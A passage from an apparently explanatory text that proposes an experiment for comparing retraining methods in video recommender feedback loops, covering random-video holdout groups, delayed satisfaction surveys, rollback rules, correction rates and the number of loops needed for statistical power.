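4. Keep another group of users outside all the loops, and show them randomly chosen videos. Use their responses to test every loop's latest model, but never for training.
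5. At intervals, give frozen copies of the models to new, randomly assigned users. Ask these users directly about their satisfaction several weeks later, and do not train on their data.
6. Set a rule for rollback in advance. Record each rollback as a result instead of dropping that loop from the comparison.

The randomly displayed videos would test whether a model had learned what people like, since its past rankings would not affect which of these videos people saw. The later surveys would test whether its recommendations served people well.

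The experiment would have to run long enough to show the long-term effects of slow methods. With b = 0.9 and two retrainings a week, full retraining would leave 6% of an initial error after 13 weeks, while steps of 0.1 would leave 77%. A test of that length would detect the slow correction but would be too short to show where the damped loop settled. Reducing the damped loop's error tenfold would take more than two years with two retrainings a week, or about eight months with daily retraining.

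Once each loop is large, the number of loops matters more than the number of users, because an early accident can affect everyone in the same loop. If final satisfaction varies between loops with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, ten loops per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.5 points. With forty loops per method, the detectable difference would fall to about 3 points. Few platforms could divide their users that many times without leaving each model short of data, so a first experiment might compare only full retraining, exploration and a fixed reference.

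The result would apply mainly to self-reinforcing feedback. A navigation service would need its own comparison, because smaller steps could stop traffic from swinging between roads, whereas they only slow a video recommender's correction.
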